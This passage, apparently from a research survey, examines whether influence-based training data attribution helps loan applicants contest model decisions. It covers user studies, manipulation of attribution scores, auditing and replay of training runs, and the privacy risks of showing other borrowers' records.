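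The other three studies recruited people with technical experience. In *DIVINE*, 20 people with a computer science background looked at training images that had influenced a clothing-recognition network. They rated the network's trustworthiness at 2.6 out of 5 after seeing the ten most influential images, and at 4.1 after seeing ten that were both influential and varied. The network was the same both times, so the choice of examples alone changed how much people trusted it. When the same people compared explanations of one misclassified image, 10 preferred the varied examples, 6 those chosen by relative influence and 4 those chosen by plain influence.

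A second experiment in *DIVINE* tested how well people understood a model from examples. Another 20 people saw points from an artificial dataset with two features, coloured by the model's prediction, and drew the line where they thought the prediction changed. On a measure where 1 means the drawn line has the right direction, the average score with ten points was 0.99 for varied influential points, 0.39 for the most influential ones and 0.33 for random ones. The most influential points did little better than random ones, probably because they lay close together. But a refused applicant isn't trying to reconstruct the whole model, and in a bank's data a varied list could leave out the one false record that affected the decision.

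*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) comes closest to testing whether people can find a fault. The researchers planted misleading patterns in film reviews, for example by adding certain pronouns to every positive review. They then asked practitioners to identify the patterns using different explanations. Those who got only a list of influential reviews spent the least time on the task, mostly because they gave up early. They had to work out why a long review had influenced the prediction.

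Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked 31 developers to configure a tool for explaining errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The developers could display one to ten training examples. Nobody chose just one, and 64% of the choices were for ten, so some developers might have wanted more. They showed no clear preference between seeing the effect of removing an example, relabelling it or giving it more weight, and their choice depended on what they thought had gone wrong.

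In earlier interviews with ten professionals, Nguyen and colleagues found that people who use machine-learning systems at work but don't build them generally had little interest in the training data. A refused applicant has more at stake but probably knows less about what to look for.

### Why the wrong record can look right

Suppose two past borrowers defaulted. The first closely resembles the applicant, and the model had given that borrower a 90% chance of defaulting, so its error on the record is 0.10. The second had a good income and a long job history, and the model had given that borrower only a 5% chance of defaulting, so its error is 0.95, which is 9.5 times as large. The factor $x^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$ in the logistic formula measures how much a borrower has in common with the applicant. If it is a third as large for the second borrower, that record still has about three times the influence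 of the first ($9.5/3\approx3.2$).

The second borrower looks to the applicant like a mistake in the list. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) similarly warns that influence functions are so sensitive to outliers that their explanations are sometimes inscrutable. The bank could help by printing the model's prediction next to each borrower's outcome. The applicant would then see that the model had predicted a low risk of default for this borrower, which is why the default changed the parameters so much.

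The first borrower is a much more convincing explanation, even though removing that record would change little. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that people can offer similar cases as explanations even when the model doesn't decide by comparing cases. It adds that people are unlikely to accept a case if they can't see why it counts as similar.

People also fill in the missing reasoning. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), lay participants who saw similar examples compared them and made up a decision process, although the examples revealed little about how the system worked. Anyone who did this in the bar exam study would have badly misunderstood the model, because the similar candidates might share a grade average or a class rank, and the model ignored both.

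Music generators raise the same problem, though they make no decisions about people. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, use audio embeddings, which describe sounds as lists of numbers, to attribute generated music to earlier recordings. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) argues that this similarity depends entirely on the program that produces the embeddings. Two songs can have similar embeddings even if the generator learned little from either.

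Similar cases can still help an applicant judge whether a decision was right. If the bank finds 200 past borrowers with the same features as the applicant and 170 of them repaid, this is strong evidence that the refusal was wrong, whether or not those records influenced the model. A short list of influential records can't provide such evidence. Dodge and colleagues found that for 16% of the people in their test data, the model's prediction contradicted the outcome for most of the identical people in the training data. But the estimate is imprecise when there are few identical people. If 12 of 22 reoffended, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

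### How to test whether examples help people contest decisions

To find out whether influential examples help, researchers would have to evaluate the challenges that people make. They could ask lay participants to act as refused applicants and randomly give them the ten most influential records, the ten most similar, ten random ones or none. The lists should have the same format and introduction, so that the word "influential" doesn't sway participants. Everyone should also see their own data and be able to look up payment histories, because a score can't show that a default never happened.

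Some refusals should contain a real fault and others should be sound. The researchers can confirm each fault by correcting it, replaying the training run and checking that the decision changes. They shouldn't plant errors only in records they know are on the influence list, since that would settle the result in advance. Some errors should be in the applicant's own data, because a list of other people's loans might distract from them.

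The researchers would record whether each participant challenged the refusal, what fault they named, and whether a reviewer accepted the challenge without knowing which list the participant had seen. They should analyze ratings of satisfaction and fairness separately. Paying participants for valid challenges and charging them for invalid ones would give them a reason to be careful.

The sound refusals are essential. Suppose people shown similar records challenge 30% of the faulty refusals and 10% of the sound ones, while people shown influential records challenge 60% and 40%. The influential records have doubled the number of justified challenges, but the gap between faulty and sound refusals is 20 percentage points in both groups. The influential records may only have made people more suspicious, which is a real risk with a method that favours odd-looking records.

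Such a study would also have to be larger than most existing ones. If 20% of participants can name a valid fault without help and the list raises this to 35%, the researchers need about 140 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With four conditions, that is about 550 people, and comparing demographic groups would take many more.

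## Manipulation, access to data and privacy

An applicant can find a fault in a list of influential loans only if the bank prepares the list honestly, and the bank may have a reason not to. The bank also controls almost everything that determines the influence scores.

| What affects the scores | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Training records | The bank, and any company that sells it data |
| Preprocessing, such as filling in missing entries | The bank |
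| The trained model | The bank |
| Attribution method and settings | The bank, or an auditor who has the model and the data |
| The applicant's features | The applicant, and the bank, which rounds and encodes them |

The bank could, without falsifying anything, compute lists with several defensible methods and damping values and show the applicant the least useful one. Naggita and LaChance found that how missing entries are handled can reorder data values, and they warn that companies buying data could use such choices to lower the price they pay.

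### Changing the scores but not the accuracy

A dishonest bank could also alter the model itself. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that someone who controls training can raise the influence scores of chosen records while keeping the model about as accurate. They used logistic regressions on features that a pretrained network had extracted from three image collections. From each collection, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each to the top of the influence ranking. They succeeded with 64% to 88% of the images when they limited the loss of accuracy to 3 percentage points, and with up to 94% when they allowed a larger loss. They also proved that some records can't reach the top under any logistic regression.

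These rankings measured influence on a whole test set, and the aim was always to raise a score. Yadav and colleagues didn't test the case of a bank that wants to hide a false default by lowering one record's score for one applicant.

They did test using influence scores to repair unfair models. They changed how confident a logistic regression was without changing any of its decisions, then used the altered model's influence scores to reweight the training data for a new model. On the Adult, German credit and COMPAS data, the new models were about as accurate as those built with the original model's scores, but their demographic parity gaps were up to 16% larger.

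The model's confidence affects influence scores because a record's score is proportional to the model's error on it. If the model gives two past borrowers with identical features a 90% chance of repaying, and only one of them repaid, the default has 9 times the influence of the repayment. If an altered model gives both borrowers a 99% chance, the default has 99 times the influence, although the model would still approve them both.

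Made-up scores are easier to catch than an altered model. In a logistic regression with 50 parameters, every applicant's list of scores comes from a gradient with 50 entries, so among the full lists for any 51 applicants, at least one must be a weighted sum of the others. Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor who can submit test cases could check this without seeing the training data. But a bank that alters its model and then computes the scores correctly would pass this check.

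The auditor needs the training data to detect an altered model. In an honestly trained logistic regression, the gradients of the records and the penalty cancel out, and retraining gives the same parameters. The manipulation is therefore easiest to detect in the kind of model that Yadav and colleagues studied. Checking whether the gradients cancel reveals little about a neural network, because they seldom do even when the developer is honest.

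An auditor who computes every score correctly can still be misled if the developer has manipulated the model. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) examined proposals to pay authors according to their books' influence on a language model's output. They trained a small model on 20 books and treated 15 of them as the work of authors who had to be paid. Further training, done without access to the scores, cut these authors' share of the payments by 62.5% when influence was estimated with TRAK and by 16.7% with LoGra.

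Another language model could still identify which book the output resembled, and did so more often than before. But the small model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of text in the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%, which few developers would accept. A milder version cut the authors' share by 35.8% and 15.3% and left accuracy at 58%. Keating and colleagues suggest that attribution shifts towards text the model has learned less well, as one would expect from the logistic formula.

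### Data suppliers, partners and applicants

Companies that sell data can also manipulate the scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied suppliers whose pay depends on how often their data rank among the most influential. By making small changes to its images or texts, a supplier could raise its pay to between 185% and 643% of what it would have earned honestly. It didn't need to see the other suppliers' data or the scores, but most of the training data had to stay the same from one round of purchases to the next. One of the two attack methods relied on the fact that outliers tend to get high scores.

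*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) found a similar weakness in scores that measure how much an image classifier has memorised a training example. A broker that sells loan records to a bank every year would have a similar opportunity, though neither team tested loan data.

Several banks may also train one model together, each training on its own loans and sharing only the resulting parameter changes. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* tested this arrangement with ten participants and small image datasets. The participant ranked last by measured contribution rose to between second and seventh place by mixing a little synthetic data into its own training. The shared model's accuracy changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points. A standard filter for suspicious updates caught the participant in at most 2% of rounds,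 while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

The scores in that experiment were Shapley values and leave-one-out values for whole participants, not influence functions. Each participant also had images of only some classes, so a participant that appeared to supply missing classes could gain a lot. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little.

Small changes to the applicant's own data can also change which training examples rank as most influential. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs of roses and sunflowers so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The network's predictions stayed the same, but on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about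 the same size changed the scores much less, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the scores may be correct both times and that the network itself is fragile. They tested 200 photographs on one network and computed influence only for its last layer. Their analysis suggests the effect grows with the number of input features. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of features and a loan application perhaps 50, so the bank's lists should be more stable. A reviewer can check by rounding the applicant's income differently, recomputing the list and seeing which records drop out.

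### What an independent check needs

An auditor first has to know that the data and model they are examining are the ones behind the refusal. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. If the bank gives a regulator the hashes of its training data, code and finished model on the day it starts using the model, it can't secretly replace any of them after a complaint.

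*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what else a developer should record and sign, including software versions, training settings, random seeds and the type of processor. The bank should add the order of the training records and any checkpoints, because some attribution methods need information from the training run. The bank should also publish its attribution method, damping and sign convention before any dispute, so that it can't choose them to suit the case.

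A third party can then retrain the model. This takes seconds for a regularised logistic regression, but a neural network may come out differently on other hardware, even with the same data, code and seeds. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. Different processors add in different orders, and these tiny differences can grow over a long training run.

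The company Gensyn removed this obstacle for one language model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes how the company fixed the order of the operations so that anyone can replay any training step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the same numbers. If a bank trained its network this way, an auditor could tell with certainty whether a replay had succeeded.

For longer runs, an auditor may have to replay a sample of the steps. Suppose the auditor replays 500 steps at random from a run of 10,000. If 100 steps were not as the bank described, the auditor would have about a 0.6% chance of missing them all, but the chance of missing a single false step would be 95%. The logs may also be false, and *SciCheck* (2026) reports that researchers have constructed logs that pass such spot checks, using less computation than honest training takes.

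Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make forgery harder by having a protected program sign a record of every training step. A verifier who has the data can later check whether the developer used a particular example or left it out. For example, a verifier could check a bank's claim that it had excluded a broker's loans. For a language model with two billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The method depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the signing program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

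A mathematical proof that a model was trained honestly would require less trust. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that such proofs were practical only for simple tasks such as linear and logistic regression, and *OVIG* (2026) still describes them as computationally demanding for large models. A bank with a simple credit model could therefore use them.

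None of these checks can show that the training records are true. If a clerk entered a default that never happened, the hash will still match and the replay will still succeed.

### Tracing a record to its source

To find out whether a recorded default happened, a reviewer has to trace the record back through every step that produced it. Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *PROXAI*, built a demonstration system for this. It uses influence functions or TracIn to find the training examples that most affected a prediction, then shows how each one was produced. It can trace individual values, so a reviewer could see whether a borrower reported an income or a program filled it in.

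Suppose a branch writes dates with the day first, but the bank's software reads them with the month first. The software then reads a payment made on 5 March (05/03) as arriving on 3 May and records a default. The reviewer can use the influence score to find one affected borrower, then use the history to find the faulty conversion, which may have affected thousands of others. Without the history, the reviewer might correct only that borrower's label.

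Documentation cards record choices that apply to the whole list. Naggita and LaChance propose a card for data values with six sections: an introduction, a flowchart of the system, the data, the valuation method, the resulting values, and ethical issues with recommendations. In their worked example, on 1,600 handwritten digits, they state how they filled in missing entries, how they measured performance, and which digits they discarded most often after ranking the data by value. They also warn against using those values to select data, because accuracy fell.

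A bank could adapt the card for influence scores by adding the damping, the seeds and the results of retraining tests for each demographic group. But the bank would write the card itself, so an auditor would still have to check it against the signed records. Naggita and LaChance also expect that it will be hard to get people to use the cards.

### Other people's records

The influential training records shown to a loan applicant are about other people, who may not want a stranger to know that they borrowed money or failed to repay it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls displaying such records a direct breach of privacy.

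Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether influence-based explanations can reveal who is in the training data. They trained logistic regressions, entered each training record as a new case, and checked whether the record appeared among the five most influential training records for its own prediction. If it did, anyone who knew a person's details could enter them and learn whether that person was in the data.

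| Dataset | Group | Share of the data | Records in their own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Everyone | 100% | 63% |
| Hospital | Children under ten | 0.2% | 100% |
| Hospital | Asian American | 0.6% | 70% |
| Hospital | Hispanic | 2% | 61% |
| Adult | Everyone | 100% | 21% |
| Adult | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| Adult | Black | 10% | 16% |
| Adult | Under 20 | 5% | 1% |

Small groups were often, but not always, more exposed. In the Adult data, almost nobody under 20 had a high income, so the model predicted this group's incomes easily and their records had little influence. The figure for young children is uncertain because each training set of 2,000 patients included only about four children under ten. With larger training sets, the share of people exposed fell but the number rose.

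Someone who could request many explanations could do more harm. Shokri and colleagues chose their queries carefully and recovered almost the entire training set from a model with many features. A bank can prevent most of this by explaining only real refusals. But Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, warn that explanation reports are themselves sensitive, since someone may share or steal them, and that no single defence protects against every kind of attack.

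### Redaction, summaries and inspection

The bank could remove names and exact figures, and show only each past borrower's occupation, age band, region and outcome. With six age bands and 20 regions, evenly spread, each combination would match about 417 of the 50,000 office workers but only 8 of the 1,000 fishers. If the bank also showed the year of each loan, and the loans spanned ten years, these details would often identify a single fisher. To give fishers the same protection as office workers, the bank would have to remove more from their records, so fishers who apply would get vaguer explanations. Redaction also prevents any applicant from checking whether a default happened, because that requires the borrower's payment history.

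A summary of the influential records reveals less than the records themselves. The bank might say that eight of the ten most influential records are defaults from one branch in the same year. The applicant might then suspect a careless branch or an unsuitable source of loans, but couldn't tell from the count if a single default was false. The bank also chooses the categories and could pick ones that hide the pattern.

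Cryptography can let an auditor verify counts of records without seeing the records themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to its data and model, and an auditor then requests calculations on them. The auditor could confirm, for example, that eight of ten records came from one branch, but not that the branch recorded the information correctly.

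A regulator or a court-appointed expert can inspect the full records, compare them with payment histories and replay the training run. This preserves the most evidence, but the applicant has to rely on someone else to notice what matters. Suppose a harbour closed for a season and the bank let local fishers postpone their payments, but its software recorded the postponed payments as defaults. An applicant from that town might immediately spot the error, which an expert could miss.

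The applicant should therefore get a summary first and be able to question the expert, who can answer without naming anyone. The expert can also contact the past borrowers, who have their own reasons to want a false default corrected.
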